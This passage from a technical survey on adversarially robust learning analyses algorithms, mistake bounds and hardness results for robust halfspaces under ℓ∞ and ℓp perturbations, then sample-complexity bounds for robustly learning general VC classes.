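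The bound grows with p, so we cannot set p to infinity, but p = 2 ln d is large enough to approximate the ℓ∞ norm. A vector with all coordinates between −1 and 1 has ℓp norm at most d^(1/p), which for this p is √e, or about 1.65. The two norms therefore differ by at most a constant factor, and the mistake bound becomes order log d/(ν²γ²).

That constant factor matters when ν is small. Gentile's learner controls the ℓq norm of the weights, where q is the dual exponent of p, and their ℓ1 norm can still be as large as √e. Rescaling them to ‖w‖₁ = 1 may then reduce the margin to about 0.61 of the intended value, which is too low for ν = 0.1. The stated bound is nevertheless correct, because a multiplicative learner that always keeps ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 achieves it:

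1. Write each weight as a difference wᵢ = uᵢ − vᵢ of two positive numbers, and keep the sum of all 2d numbers equal to 1. Start with all of them equal to 1/(2d).
2. After a mistake on (x, y), multiply each uᵢ by exp(νγyxᵢ) and each vᵢ by exp(−νγyxᵢ), then rescale so that the sum is 1 again.

We can bound the number of mistakes by tracking the relative entropy between these 2d numbers and the corresponding numbers for w*. It starts at no more than ln(2d) and is never negative. On a mistake, w* has a score of at least γ and w has a score of at most (1−ν)γ, and a short calculation shows that the update reduces the relative entropy by at least ν²γ²/2. The learner therefore makes at most 2·ln(2d)/(ν²γ²) mistakes.

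Substituting the mistake bounds into the number of runs gives the running times that Diakonikolas and colleagues state:

- for ℓp perturbation with fixed p: (1/δ)^O(p/(ν²γ²)) · poly(d/ε)
- for ℓ∞ perturbation: d^O(log(1/δ)/(ν²γ²)) · poly(1/ε)

In the ℓ∞ case, M contains a factor of log d. Since (1/δ)^(log d) = d^(log(1/δ)), d is raised to a power that grows with 1/γ².

If δ and ν are constants, the running times are 2^O(1/γ²)·poly(d/ε) for Euclidean perturbation and d^O(1/γ²)·poly(1/ε) for ℓ∞. With γ = 1/4, d = 1,000 and all constants ignored, the main factors are 2^16 = 65,536 for Euclidean perturbation and 1000^16 = 10^48 for ℓ∞. The real constants make both algorithms impractical. With ν = 1/2, the explicit mistake bound for the multiplicative learner is 972, and even with δ = 1 the guaranteed success probability of a run is only about 10^(−586). The comparison is therefore about how the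 two times grow at equal γ, and the same γ is a different requirement in each norm.

The reduction also explains why the exponent in the Euclidean case contains log(1/δ) instead of the 1/δ in the 2019 algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues. A smaller δ only makes a useful draw less likely. For δ = 0.01, log(1/δ) is about 4.6 and 1/δ is 100.

### L1 polynomial regression

An improper learner can reduce 1/γ² in the exponent to 1/γ, at least for the 0-1 loss. The method is L1 polynomial regression, from Kalai, Klivans and colleagues (2006), in *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*. It fits a polynomial of degree D to the labels and then turns the polynomial's values into predictions:

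1. Find the polynomial P of degree at most D that minimizes the average of |P(x) − y| over the sample.
2. Choose the threshold t between −1 and 1 for which the classifier that outputs +1 when P(x) ≥ t makes the fewest mistakes on the sample.

Step 1 is a linear program with one coefficient for each product of up to D coordinates, at most about d^(D+1) in all.

*Weighted Polynomial Approximations* (2014) describes this as essentially the only known technique for agnostic learning of high-dimensional halfspaces, and *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) still starts from it. Kalai and colleagues needed assumptions about the data, such as a uniform distribution on a sphere, to show that a low-degree polynomial can approximate a halfspace. A margin can replace those assumptions, and a few more steps then extend their proof to a guarantee for ℓ∞ margins.

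Let q be a polynomial in one variable such that q(s) is within ε of the sign of s when γ ≤ |s| ≤ 1, and between −1 − ε and 1 + ε when |s| < γ. Let w* again be the best halfspace for margin γ. Its scores ⟨w*, x⟩ lie between −1 and 1, so q(⟨w*, x⟩) is a polynomial in x of the same degree as q that is within ε of the halfspace's label whenever |⟨w*, x⟩| ≥ γ.

- On a point that w* classifies with margin γ, this polynomial is within ε of the label y. On every other point it is within 2 + ε. Its average distance from the labels is therefore at most 2·OPT_γ + ε.
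- The learner does not know w*, but the polynomial P from step 1 fits the sample at least as well. With enough examples, its average distance from the labels is also at most 2·OPT_γ + ε, up to a small sampling error.
- If the threshold t were uniformly random between −1 and 1, the classifier would be wrong on (x, y) only if t fell between P(x) and y. For P(x) = 0.4 and y = 1, that has probability 0.3, and in general it is at most |P(x) − y|/2. The average error over all thresholds is therefore at most OPT_γ + ε/2, and the best threshold does at least as well.

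The learner thus reaches standard error OPT_γ + ε, with no constant factor in front of OPT_γ. Using absolute rather than squared distance matters because flipping the label of a point changes |P(x) − y| by at most 2, but changes the squared distance by 4|P(x)|, which has no fixed limit. For squared distances, Kalai and colleagues obtain only errors of the form O(OPT_0 + ε).

The running time depends on the degree of q, and a degree of order log(1/ε)/γ is enough. *Bounded Independence Fools Halfspaces* (2009) constructs such a polynomial in two stages. It starts from a function that rises linearly from −1 to 1 across the margin, which a polynomial of degree about 1/γ can approximate to within a small constant. An amplifying polynomial of degree about log(1/ε) then pushes values near 1 or −1 much closer to them, much as a majority vote of many fairly reliable voters is almost always right.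 Composing the two polynomials multiplies their degrees. *Approximability and proof complexity* (2012) states explicitly that such a polynomial can stay bounded inside the margin.

A better choice of q would not lower the degree much, since *Principal Component Projection Without Principal Component Analysis* (2016) notes that this degree is optimal up to an additional term of order log(1/γ)/γ. That result is for polynomials that must work for all scores outside the margin, and a lower degree can be enough for particular halfspaces. For example, the OR of d bits, written as a halfspace, has an ℓ∞ margin of about 1/(2d), so the general bound gives a degree of order d·log(1/ε), but Kalai and colleagues use a known polynomial for OR whose degree is of order √d·log(1/ε).

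The total running time is d^O(log(1/ε)/γ). The table gives the exponent of d for each of the three ℓ∞ algorithms at ε = 0.01, with ν and δ held constant and constant factors ignored.

| Algorithm | Guarantee | Exponent of d | γ = 1/4 | γ = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate search | robust error at most OPT_γ + ε | log(1/ε)/γ² | 74 | 460 |
| Reduction from online learning | robust error at most (1 + δ)·OPT_γ + ε | 1/γ² | 16 | 100 |
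| L1 polynomial regression | standard error at most OPT_γ + ε | log(1/ε)/γ | 18 | 46 |

Polynomial regression is faster than the online reduction only when log(1/ε) is smaller than 1/γ. For fixed γ, the online reduction's running time is polynomial in 1/ε with a fixed degree, whereas regression's has log(1/ε) in the exponent of d. If the learner also accepts an error factor of 1 + δ, the polynomial q only needs an accuracy of about δ·OPT_γ, and log(1/(δ·OPT_γ)) replaces log(1/ε) whenever it is smaller. The logarithm then slows regression substantially only if the best halfspace is nearly perfect.

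Regression also needs more data. Kalai and colleagues use a sample polynomial in the number of monomials, which is d^O(D). With an ℓ∞ margin, the learner can use a smaller sample by limiting the sum of the absolute values of P's coefficients. The coefficients of q(⟨w*, x⟩) have an absolute sum of at most 2^O(D), and every monomial lies between −1 and 1, so the margin argument for ℓ1-constrained weights gives a sample size of (1/ε)^O(1/γ) · log d. This is much smaller than d^O(D), but it still grows exponentially with 1/γ, whereas the proper learner's sample grows only with 1/γ². In the Euclidean case, the learner in *Learning Kernel-Based Halfspaces with the Zero-One Loss* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Sridharan, 2010) also uses a sample that grows exponentially with 1/γ.

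The regression's output is not guaranteed to be robust, because Step 1 controls P only at the unperturbed points and a high-degree polynomial can change sign a short distance away. With a suitable q, the polynomial q(⟨w*, x⟩) would be robust at radius (1−ν)γ, but the regression may return a different polynomial that fits the sample equally well. One could instead minimize the largest value of |P(z) − y| over the cube around each x. That problem is still convex in the coefficients of P, but evaluating the objective requires maximizing a polynomial over a cube, which is NP-hard for degree 2 and above. Diakonikolas and colleagues left open whether an improper learner can be significantly faster than theirs when its output must also be robust.

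## The lower bound for ℓ∞ margins, 2020, and its limits

Under ℓ∞ perturbation, the proper algorithm of 2020 takes time d^O(1/γ²) · poly(1/ε) when ν and δ are constants. In the same paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a lower bound of almost the same form, Theorem 3. Assuming the randomized version of Gap-ETH, there is a constant ν > 0 for which no proper ν-robust 1.5-agnostic learner runs in time

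f(1/γ) · d^o(1/γ²) · poly(1/ε),

however fast the function f grows. Here o(1/γ²) stands for any exponent that grows more slowly than 1/γ² as γ shrinks, such as 1/γ^1.9.

Gap-ETH is false, so Theorem 3 no longer gives a reason to believe this. But most of its proof is a reduction that needs no assumption. Combined with a weaker assumption about 3-SAT, the reduction probably still shows that proper learning is harder under ℓ∞ perturbation than under Euclidean perturbation.

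### Why the power of d matters

In the running time of the 2020 algorithm, the exponent of d does not depend on γ for ℓp perturbation with any fixed finite p ≥ 2, but it grows as γ shrinks for ℓ∞ perturbation.

If the running time for fixed p grows like d², doubling the number of coordinates d multiplies it by 4 at every γ. Ignoring constants in the exponent, the same doubling multiplies the ℓ∞ running time by 2^100, or about 10^30, at γ = 0.1, and by 2^400, or about 10^120, at γ = 0.05. Under Gap-ETH, no proper learner can avoid this growth, even one whose running time includes an enormous factor f(1/γ).

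### Label Cover

The proof starts from Label Cover, a constraint problem on a bipartite graph. A small example is a ring of four lamps, numbered 1 to 4, in which neighbouring lamps must differ.

- The left vertices are the four neighbouring pairs, 12, 23, 34 and 41. The possible labels of a pair are the settings of its two lamps that obey the rule, "on, off" and "off, on".
- The right vertices are the four lamps. An edge joins each lamp to the two pairs that contain it, and the edge's projection reads the setting of that lamp from the pair's label.

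A labelling covers a right vertex if the labels of all its neighbours project to the same value. Lamp 2, for example, is covered if pairs 12 and 23 give it the same setting. If lamps 1 and 3 are on and lamps 2 and 4 are off, the corresponding labelling covers all four lamps. If the rule for pair 41 is changed so that its lamps must match, no labelling covers more than three lamps, because the other three rules force lamps 1 and 4 to differ.

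Let k be the number of left vertices and n the size of the instance, which counts every combination of a vertex and a label. Trying all labellings takes time about n^k. Pasin Manurangsi, one of the paper's three authors, had proved earlier in 2020 that, under Gap-ETH, no algorithm running in time f(k) · n^o(k) can distinguish these two cases:

- some labelling covers every right vertex;
- under every labelling, fewer than a fraction μ of the right vertices have even two neighbours that agree.

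This holds for any constant μ > 0 and any fixed number Δ ≥ 2 of neighbours per right vertex.

The learning reduction also requires that the right vertices can be divided into blocks so that each left vertex has exactly one neighbour in each block. In the ring, lamps 2 and 4 form one block and lamps 1 and 3 form the other. Manurangsi's instances have one right vertex for every group of Δ left vertices, and Zsolt Baranyai proved in 1975 that these groups can be divided into such blocks whenever Δ divides k.

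### Why one constraint at a time is not enough

The reduction from Label Cover to a learning problem uses one weight for each pair of a left vertex and a label. If some labelling covers everything, the intended halfspace gives weight 1/k to the chosen label of each left vertex and 0 to every other label. The nonzero weights are 1/k because the ℓ1 scaling requires k equal weights to sum to 1.

Most earlier hardness proofs for noisy halfspaces used points that each test one constraint, and Diakonikolas and colleagues call these reductions local. For example, one point might check that pair 12 puts as much weight on "lamp 2 is on" as pair 23 does, and another might check that the labels of a single left vertex have total weight at least 1/k.

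A local test involves only a few of the intended non-zero weights, each of size 1/k, so it can only support a margin of order 1/k. For example, to let the intended halfspace pass the second test with margin γ, we must relax the requirement from 1/k to 1/k − γ. Once γ reaches 1/k, a halfspace that gives this left vertex no weight satisfies the requirement.

If the margin γ is about 1/k, the exponent k in the Label Cover bound becomes 1/γ, so a local reduction rules out only running times of d^o(1/γ). An exponent of 1/γ² requires a margin of about 1/√k. For k = 10,000, the margin would have to be about 0.01 instead of 0.0001. This problem did not arise in the 2019 Euclidean lower bound, because k equal weights with total squared length 1 each have size 1/√k.

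### Testing a whole block with random signs

Diakonikolas and colleagues get the larger margin by testing all the constraints in a block with a single point:

1. Pick a block at random. For every right vertex in the block and every value it could take, toss a coin to choose a sign, +1 or −1.
2. The new point has one coordinate for each combination of a left vertex and a label. In the chosen block, that left vertex has one neighbour, and the label projects to some value there. Set the coordinate to the sign of that value.
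3. Give the point the label +1.

A halfspace w assigns the same sign to all the weight that projects to the same value. The score is therefore the sum, over all values, of the sign times the total weight projecting to that value.

In the ring, take the block of lamps 2 and 4 and the labelling that switches both off. Pairs 12 and 23 each put weight 1/4 on "lamp 2 is off", for a total of 1/2, and the other two pairs together put 1/2 on "lamp 4 is off". The score is ±1/2 ± 1/2, which equals 1 with probability 1/4. If the pairs disagree about both lamps, there are four separate totals of 1/4, and the score equals 1 only if all four signs are positive, which has probability 1/16.

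The difference is much larger with more vertices. A sum of T random signs typically has size √T, so T equal totals of 1/T give a score with standard deviation 1/√T. Labels that agree leave fewer and larger totals, which cancel less. For k = 10,000 and Δ = 100, a block has 100 right vertices:

| | Every right vertex covered | No two neighbours agree |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero totals in the block | 100 | 10,000 |
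| Size of each total | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Standard deviation of the score | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Probability of a score of at least 0.1 | about 18% | below 10^(−22) |

In general, the good labelling has a standard deviation of √(Δ/k) and the bad one 1/√k. Since Δ is a constant, the test works at a margin of order 1/√k.

### Points that keep the weights even

The calculation so far assumes that the weights come from a labelling, but a learner may output any halfspace. For example, it could put a weight of 0.1 on a single label, which would add 0.1 to half of the random-sign scores whatever the other labels are. The reduction needs extra points to prevent this.

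They use one extra coordinate, with an intended weight of 1/2, to supply the constants in the inequalities below. The intended weights on the chosen labels shrink to 1/(2k), and the scores in the table shrink by half with them. A halfspace that classifies all the further points with margin γ must satisfy these conditions:

- The extra coordinate has weight 1/2, and the other weights also add up to 1/2.
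- For every set of left vertices, the weights of their labels add up to at least the set's proportional share, which is 1/(2k) per vertex.
- Take any small group of pairs, each consisting of a left vertex and a value in some block. The weights that project to those values add up to at least 0 and at most 1/(2k) per pair.

The learner only has to achieve margin (1 − ν)γ, so it can miss each of these bounds by roughly νγ.

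The random-sign points are much rarer than any of the others. A halfspace whose error is close to the optimum must therefore classify all the other points correctly and make all its mistakes on random-sign points. (The probabilities as printed guarantee this only when n is at least about 2^k, because there are 2^k sets of left vertices to check. The theorem is unaffected, because exhaustive search solves smaller instances in time about 2^(k²), which the factor f(k) absorbs.)

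Diakonikolas and colleagues set the margin a little lower than in the table, so that when a good labelling exists, the intended halfspace fails on at most 60% of the random-sign points. If every labelling is bad, every halfspace fails on more than 96% of these points at radius (1 − ν)γ. The second failure rate is more than 1.6 times the first, so a learner with α = 1.5 and a small enough ε distinguishes the two cases.

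### From a good halfspace back to a labelling

To justify the 96% figure, Diakonikolas and colleagues suppose that a halfspace correctly classifies at least 4% of the random-sign points and all of the other points. They then construct a labelling from that halfspace.

1. In more than 1% of the blocks, the halfspace must classify at least 1% of the random-sign points correctly.
2. In such a block, the score is at least (1 − ν)γ with probability at least 1%, so the average squared score is at least about 0.01γ². With the paper's parameters, γ is about 50/√k, which makes this 25/k. Because the signs are independent, the average squared score equals the sum of the squares of the block's totals.
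3. A few left vertices may have labels with a combined weight above 1/k. The other points keep their influence small, and the proof sets them aside. What remains still has a sum of squares of at least 2/k.
4. If no two left vertices put weight on the same value, the sum of squares would be at most 1/k. The rest must come from products of weights that belong to different left vertices but project to the same value.
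5. Choose a label for each left vertex at random, with probabilities proportional to the absolute weights. The products in step 4 then give a lower bound on the chance that two neighbours of a right vertex agree.

On average, this random labelling makes two neighbours agree at a constant fraction μ of the right vertices, so at least one labelling achieves at least that fraction, which is impossible if every labelling is bad.

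The learning problem has at most n + 1 coordinates, 1/γ is of order √k, and ε can be as small as n^(−O(√k)). With these parameters, a learner that beat the bound in Theorem 3 would solve Label Cover in time f(O(√k)) · n^o(k) · n^O(√k), which is less than Manurangsi's theorem allows.

### After the refutation of Gap-ETH

Manurangsi's theorem assumes Gap-ETH, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026 along with ETH. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm is deterministic and counts all the satisfying assignments of a formula, so it refutes the randomized version too. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), the theorem that OpenAI checked in the proof assistant Lean has a slightly larger exponent than the paper's, with (log log n)² in place of log log n. The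 bound is still 2^o(n), so the difference does not matter here.

In 2020, Diakonikolas and colleagues asked whether ETH alone was enough for their lower bound. Later work came close to showing that it is. Guruswami, Lin and colleagues (2023) proved in *Parameterized Inapproximability Hypothesis under ETH* that, under ETH, no algorithm running in time f(k) times a fixed polynomial can distinguish satisfiable constraint problems on k variables from those in which every assignment violates a constant fraction of the constraints. Earlier proofs assumed Gap-ETH. Guruswami, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Almost Optimal Time Lower Bound for Approximating Parameterized Clique, CSP, and More*, raised the bound to n^(k^(1−o(1))), almost the n^k of exhaustive search.

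According to *Mind the Gap?* (2025), a PCP construction for 3-SAT that increases the size of the formula by only a constant factor would prove that ETH implies Gap-ETH, but whether one exists was a long-standing open question. The refutation of ETH makes the implication trivially true, since a false statement implies everything. A proof from ETH can also no longer support the learning bound.

The reduction from Label Cover to learning is still valid and works with any other lower bound for the two-case problem. If that problem requires time n^(k^c) for some constant c between 1/2 and 1, then the exponent of d in a proper learner's running time must grow about as fast as (1/γ)^(2c). Here c must exceed 1/2 because the small ε already contributes a factor of n^O(√k) to the running time.

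The October algorithm does not obviously solve the two-case problem faster, because it handles formulas whose clauses contain a fixed number of variables. Writing the k labels in binary takes only about k·log n variables, but ruling out a bad pair of labels then takes a clause with up to about 2·log n variables. Splitting such clauses into short ones adds far too many variables for the algorithm to help. Computational Complexity lists a similar bound, f(k) · n^o(k) for finding k-cliques, among the results that had followed from ETH.

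The Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI also proved in October, concerns a form of Label Cover with one-to-one projections. The conjecture gives NP-hardness for instances with many vertices and a fixed number of labels. The learning bound instead requires instances with few left vertices and many labels.

A weaker version of Theorem 3 should follow from the assumption that also rescues the Euclidean lower bound, that no randomized algorithm solves 3-SAT with N variables in time 2^(N^c) for any constant c < 1. The argument would run as follows:

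1. Use a known PCP construction to turn a formula into one with a gap. This increases N by only a logarithmic factor raised to some power.
2. Divide the new formula into k parts, where k is a small power of N, and turn it into a Label Cover instance of size about 2^(N/k).
3. Suppose a proper learner ran in time 2^poly(1/γ) · d^((1/γ)^1.9) · poly(1/ε). Since 1/γ is of order √k, the first factor is 2^poly(k), which is small if k is a small enough power of N. The second is about 2^(N/k^0.05), up to a constant in the exponent, and the third is 2^O(N/√k). All three are below 2^(N^c) for some c < 1, which contradicts the assumption.

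The same calculation works for any fixed power below 2 in place of 1.9. It assumes that Manurangsi's construction still works when k grows with N, which needs checking.

This version limits the factor f(1/γ) to 2^poly(1/γ), whereas Theorem 3 allowed any function. The weaker bound still separates ℓ∞ from ℓp with fixed p, because the running time for fixed p is 2^O(p/γ²) · poly(d/ε). If the assumption holds and the construction works, no proper learner achieves such a running time under ℓ∞.

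### A margin loss of one part in 10^25

Theorem 3 covers "some constant ν > 0" but does not give its size. A NeurIPS referee who reviewed the paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues asked how small ν has to be and whether 0.1 would work.

For the intended halfspace to classify 40% of the random-sign points correctly, the margin can be at most about 0.253 standard deviations of its score. This requires Δ to be at least about 156,000. The proof sets ν = (0.1/Δ)⁴, so ν is at most about 1.7·10^(−25). The theorem therefore applies only to learners that lose at most about one part in 10^25 of the radius. It does not cover ν = 0.1, which Diakonikolas and colleagues give as an example of an interesting setting.

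The random-sign test would still work with a much larger loss. In the example with k = 10,000, a learner with ν = 0.5 needs a score of only 0.05. For the bad labelling, that score is still five standard deviations from the mean and has a probability of about three in ten million. The points that keep the weights even would fail, however, because they would allow an error of about 0.05 in each sum. That is 500 times the size of an intended weight, so a halfspace could concentrate its weight on a few labels. A better way to enforce even weights might therefore extend the lower bound to values of ν that matter in practice.

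The random-sign test fails at ν = 1. The learner then needs only positive scores, and every halfspace gets a positive score on about half of the random-sign points, apart from ties, because positive and negative signs are equally likely. This holds whether or not the labels agree, so a lower bound for this case would need a different test.

Diakonikolas and colleagues left the case ν = 1 open, and it appears to be open still in December 2026. It matters for the comparison between robust and ordinary learning. At ν = 1, the benchmark is still OPT_γ, but only the standard error of the learner's output counts. There are two possibilities:

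- A proper learner for ν = 1 might run in time f(1/γ) · poly(d/ε). Together with a lower bound for small ν, this would show that a robust output costs more time than an accurate one.
- The problem might be just as hard at ν = 1. The difficulty would then come from competing with OPT_γ on noisy data, and making the output robust would add little.

Under Euclidean perturbation, the problem remains hard at ν = 1, because the 2019 lower bound, which rests on an assumption about 3-SAT, also covers that case. For ℓ∞, Theorem 3 would not have settled whether this is true even if Gap-ETH were true. Known algorithms don't settle it either. The exponent in the 2020 algorithm's running time is proportional to 1/(ν²γ²), so going from ν = 0.1 to ν = 1 divides it by 100, but it still grows with 1/γ².

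### Larger error factors and larger ε

The bound holds for every constant α below 2, and 1.5 is a convenient choice. The method cannot reach 2, because the intended halfspace fails on about half of the random-sign points, so any other halfspace can fail on at most about twice as many. For Euclidean perturbation, the 2019 lower bound covers every constant α.

Algorithms get faster as α grows. In the 2020 reduction from online learning under ℓ∞, the exponent of d falls to about 1/(αν²γ²) when α is large. Diakonikolas and colleagues also left open whether a learner with α = 10 could avoid the growth in 1/γ² altogether.

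The intended halfspace also has an extremely small robust error on the hard distributions. The random-sign points have total probability at most 0.00025/n, so this error is at most 0.00015/n, or 1.5·10^(−10) for an instance of size one million. A learner that aims for ε = 0.01 can ignore the random-sign points. It can put weight 1/2 on the extra coordinate and divide the other half equally among all the labels, which classifies all the remaining points with margin γ. The theorem therefore does not rule out faster proper learners whose running time grows more than polynomially in 1/ε.

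### Improper learners

Like the older NP-hardness proofs for halfspaces, this proof does not cover improper learners. Every point in the construction has the label +1. A halfspace through the origin cannot give every point that label with a margin, but an improper learner can output the classifier that always predicts +1, which has robust error 0. Replacing half of the points (x, +1) by (−x, −1) would make this classifier fail without changing the robust error of any such halfspace, but that alone would not make the task hard for improper learners.

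Polynomial regression, the improper method, runs in time d^O(log(1/ε)/γ). On the hard distributions, log(1/ε) is larger than log n, so regression is slower than the proper algorithm. For constant ε, its exponent is of order 1/γ, but the lower bound for proper learners does not cover constant ε. Regression therefore does not show that improper learners are faster under ℓ∞.

Daniely's theorem also leaves open the possibility of a fast improper learner. It concerns running times polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/γ, so it does not exclude time f(1/γ) · poly(d/ε), where the power of d stays fixed as γ shrinks.

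## Sample size for general classes of classifiers, 2019 to 2026

Learning robust halfspaces can take a lot of computing time but needs few extra examples, because their robust losses have the same VC dimension as the halfspaces themselves. For other classes, the VC dimension of the robust losses can be arbitrarily larger than that of the class, and the usual argument then gives no guarantee. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that every class of finite VC dimension is still robustly learnable, although some classes require an improper learner. Their bound on the number of examples could be exponential in the VC dimension. Two papers from August and September 2026 reduced it to the sample size of ordinary learning.

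### A class that no proper learner can learn robustly

The natural robust learner is the robust empirical risk minimizer (RERM), which picks the member of the class with the fewest robust errors on the sample. Montasser and colleagues construct a class on which every proper learner, including RERM, fails even on clean data.

For a learner that will see n examples, the construction uses 3n points far enough apart that the ℓ∞ cubes of radius γ around them do not overlap. The class has one classifier for each choice of n cubes. That classifier predicts +1 everywhere except at one point in each chosen cube, called a hole, which is not at the cube's centre. No two classifiers share a hole.

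The VC dimension of this class is 1. To label two points in all four ways, a class needs one classifier that labels both −1 and another that labels only the first −1. The first point would then be a hole of two classifiers, which the construction rules out.

Let the data be spread evenly over 2n of the 3n points, all with label +1. Every classifier in the class has standard error 0, but its robust error depends on where its holes are, because the adversary can move a point into any hole in that point's cube. A classifier whose holes all lie in the n cubes without data has robust error 0, so the data are clean.

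After n examples, the learner has seen at most n of the 2n data points. It should put the holes in cubes where it has seen no data, but each of these contains data with probability at least 1/2, and the learner cannot tell from the sample which ones do. On average, at least n/2 of the holes end up in cubes with data, so the expected robust error is at least (n/2)/(2n) = 1/4.

A larger sample is enough to learn this class, so Montasser and colleagues combine the classes for all n into one, whose VC dimension is still 1. No proper learner, including one that minimizes some other loss over the class, can robustly learn the combined class from any finite number of examples. The construction works for balls in any metric, including ℓ∞ cubes.

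An improper learner can output the classifier that always predicts +1, which has robust error 0 on these data. It can build this classifier by taking the majority vote of any three different members of the class for a given n, because no two of them share a hole.

Classifiers with isolated holes are artificial. Montasser and colleagues left open whether proper learning also fails for natural classes, such as neural networks with a fixed architecture.

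### The boosting learner of 2019

Majority votes also give a robust learner for every class of finite VC dimension. On clean data, the 2019 method works as follows:

1. Run RERM on every subset of about VC training examples. This gives a finite list of classifiers.
2. Replace the sample by all allowed perturbations of its points, each with the original label. This set is usually infinite, but two points are interchangeable if every classifier on the list gives them the same label. It is therefore enough to keep one point of each kind.
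3. Run a boosting algorithm on these points. In each round, it puts more weight on points that the earlier choices got wrong and picks a classifier from the list with weighted error below 1/3.
4. Output the majority vote of the chosen classifiers.

The list contains a suitable classifier for step 3. By the standard theory of clean data, for any weights there are about VC points such that every classifier in the class that fits them has weighted error below 1/3. Each of these points is a perturbation of a training example. Running RERM on those examples returns a classifier that is right on all their perturbations, so it fits the points. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen classifiers are right at any given perturbed point, so the vote makes no robust errors on the sample.

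Montasser and colleagues bound the robust error on new data by showing that a small part of the sample determines the vote. Their argument uses the dual VC dimension VC*, which swaps the roles of points and classifiers. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers such that, for every subset of them, some point gets the label +1 from exactly that subset. If the learner keeps only order VC* of the chosen classifiers, picked at random, their majority can still be right at every perturbed point. Each classifier comes from about VC examples, so the whole vote is determined by k examples, where k is of order VC·VC*.

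If k of the n examples determine a classifier that is robustly correct on all n, then with probability at least 1 − τ its robust error is at most

(k ln n + ln(1/τ)) / (n − k).

For k = 100, n = 100,000 and τ = 0.01, this is about 1.2%.

The resulting sample size is of order VC·VC*/ε on clean data and VC·VC*/ε² on noisy data, up to logarithmic factors. VC* is always below 2^(VC+1), and for some classes it equals 2^(VC+1) − 1. If VC = 10, for example, VC* can be 2,047. With ε = 0.01 and clean data, the bound is then about two million examples, compared with 1,000 for ordinary learning, ignoring constants and logarithms. For halfspaces, VC* is of order d, so the clean-data bound is of order d²/ε, which is worse than the guarantee for RERM alone.

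The computation is far worse, because the method runs RERM about n^VC times, which is 10^30 times for VC = 10 and n = 1,000. The boosting step takes even longer.

### Competing at a slightly larger radius

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, studied general classes under the relaxation that Diakonikolas and colleagues used for halfspaces. The learned classifier only has to be robust at radius (1 − ν)γ, but its error is compared with the best robust error at radius γ. Ashtiani and colleagues use the relaxation to reduce the number of examples needed, not the computing time. They also argue that it matters little in practice, because nobody knows exactly which radius is right.

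They analyse perturb-and-smooth, a method that resembles techniques used in practice. It replaces each training point with a random point from the cube of radius γ around it and trains an ordinary learner on the result. To label a new point z, it takes the learned classifier's majority label within the small cube of radius νγ around z.

This smoothing removes isolated holes. The smoothed classifier is wrong at z only if the original one is wrong on at least half of the small cube around z. If z is within (1 − ν)γ of a data point x, the small cube lies inside the large cube of radius γ around x and fills a fraction ν^d of it. So an error at z means the original classifier is wrong on at least a fraction ν^d/2 of the large cube. To make this rare, the ordinary learner needs an error of order ε·ν^d, which takes about (1/ν)^d times as many examples as an error of ε, or ten billion times as many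 when ν = 0.1 and d = 10.

Without tolerance, the method can fail no matter how many examples it gets. Suppose the data lie on a line at −1 and 1, with opposite labels, and the adversary can move a point by any distance less than 1. Among classifiers with a single threshold, only the one with its threshold at exactly 0 is robust. The random training points come close to 0, but the learner can never determine from them exactly where to put the threshold.

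A second learner in the same paper replaces the factor (1/ν)^d with d·log(1/ν). It uses boosting, which reduces the training error exponentially with the number of rounds, so reaching an error of order ν^d takes about d·log(1/ν) rounds. On noisy data, this learner needs about VC·d·log(1/ν)/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors.

In 2025, Ashtiani and colleagues proved a similar bound for a much simpler learner, which runs RERM once at radius γ and smooths the result. Smoothing leaves only errors that fill at least ν^d/2 of a large cube, and about VC/ν^d well-chosen points in the cube are enough to detect every such error. If the adversary can choose among only k points, the robust losses have VC dimension at most of order VC·log k. On clean data, the learner therefore needs

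VC · (log VC + d·log(1/ν)) / ε

examples, up to further logarithmic factors. For an image with 784 pixels and ν = 0.1, d·log(1/ν) is about 1,800. Compared with the 2019 bound, tolerance replaces the factor VC* by roughly this number, which helps only if VC* is large. It does not help for halfspaces.

Smoothing is also an improper step, since the smoothed classifier may not belong to the class. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that an improper step is necessary, because for Euclidean balls there are classes of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, even with tolerance.

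The 2025 paper also covers learners with extra unlabelled data. On clean data, the number of labels they need depends mainly on the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every way while keeping the label constant across each point's perturbation set. This size can be much smaller than the VC dimension. For halfspaces with Euclidean perturbations of radius γ and data in the unit ball, it is at most about 1/γ², regardless of the number of coordinates. On noisy data, this many labels is enough to reach about three times the best robust error, plus ε, but not the best robust error plus ε.

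### A vote among robust minimizers

Until August 2026, all known bounds for learning at the full radius contained VC* or something similar. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, removed it using bagging, a method that Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. Bagging trains the same learner on many random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. Here the learner is RERM:

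1. Pick a random number t between n/4 and n − 1, and draw t examples with replacement from the first t examples of the sample.
2. Run RERM on them.
3. Repeat this order VC* + log(1/τ) times, and output the majority vote.

On clean data, the vote has robust error of order (VC + log(1/τ))/n with probability at least 1 − τ. About VC/ε examples are therefore enough, just as in ordinary learning. The perturbation sets can be arbitrary, and the bound depends on the radius and the number of coordinates only through VC.

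The proof uses the fact that a vote fails on x only if at least half of the classifiers are wrong at the same perturbed point. Suppose we choose one perturbation φ(x) for each x before drawing the sample. Labelling φ(x) correctly is then an ordinary learning problem with VC dimension at most VC. RERM makes no mistakes on the training data for this problem, because it correctly labels every perturbation of its training examples. So for most x, only a small fraction of the possible samples lead to a classifier that is wrong at φ(x).

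This holds for every choice of φ, including the one that picks the point where the largest fraction of these classifiers is wrong. The argument does not work for a single RERM, because the worst perturbation depends on the classifier it returns, so we cannot choose φ in advance. In the class with holes, a single classifier can have holes near a quarter of the data, but almost no two classifiers in the vote are wrong at the same point.

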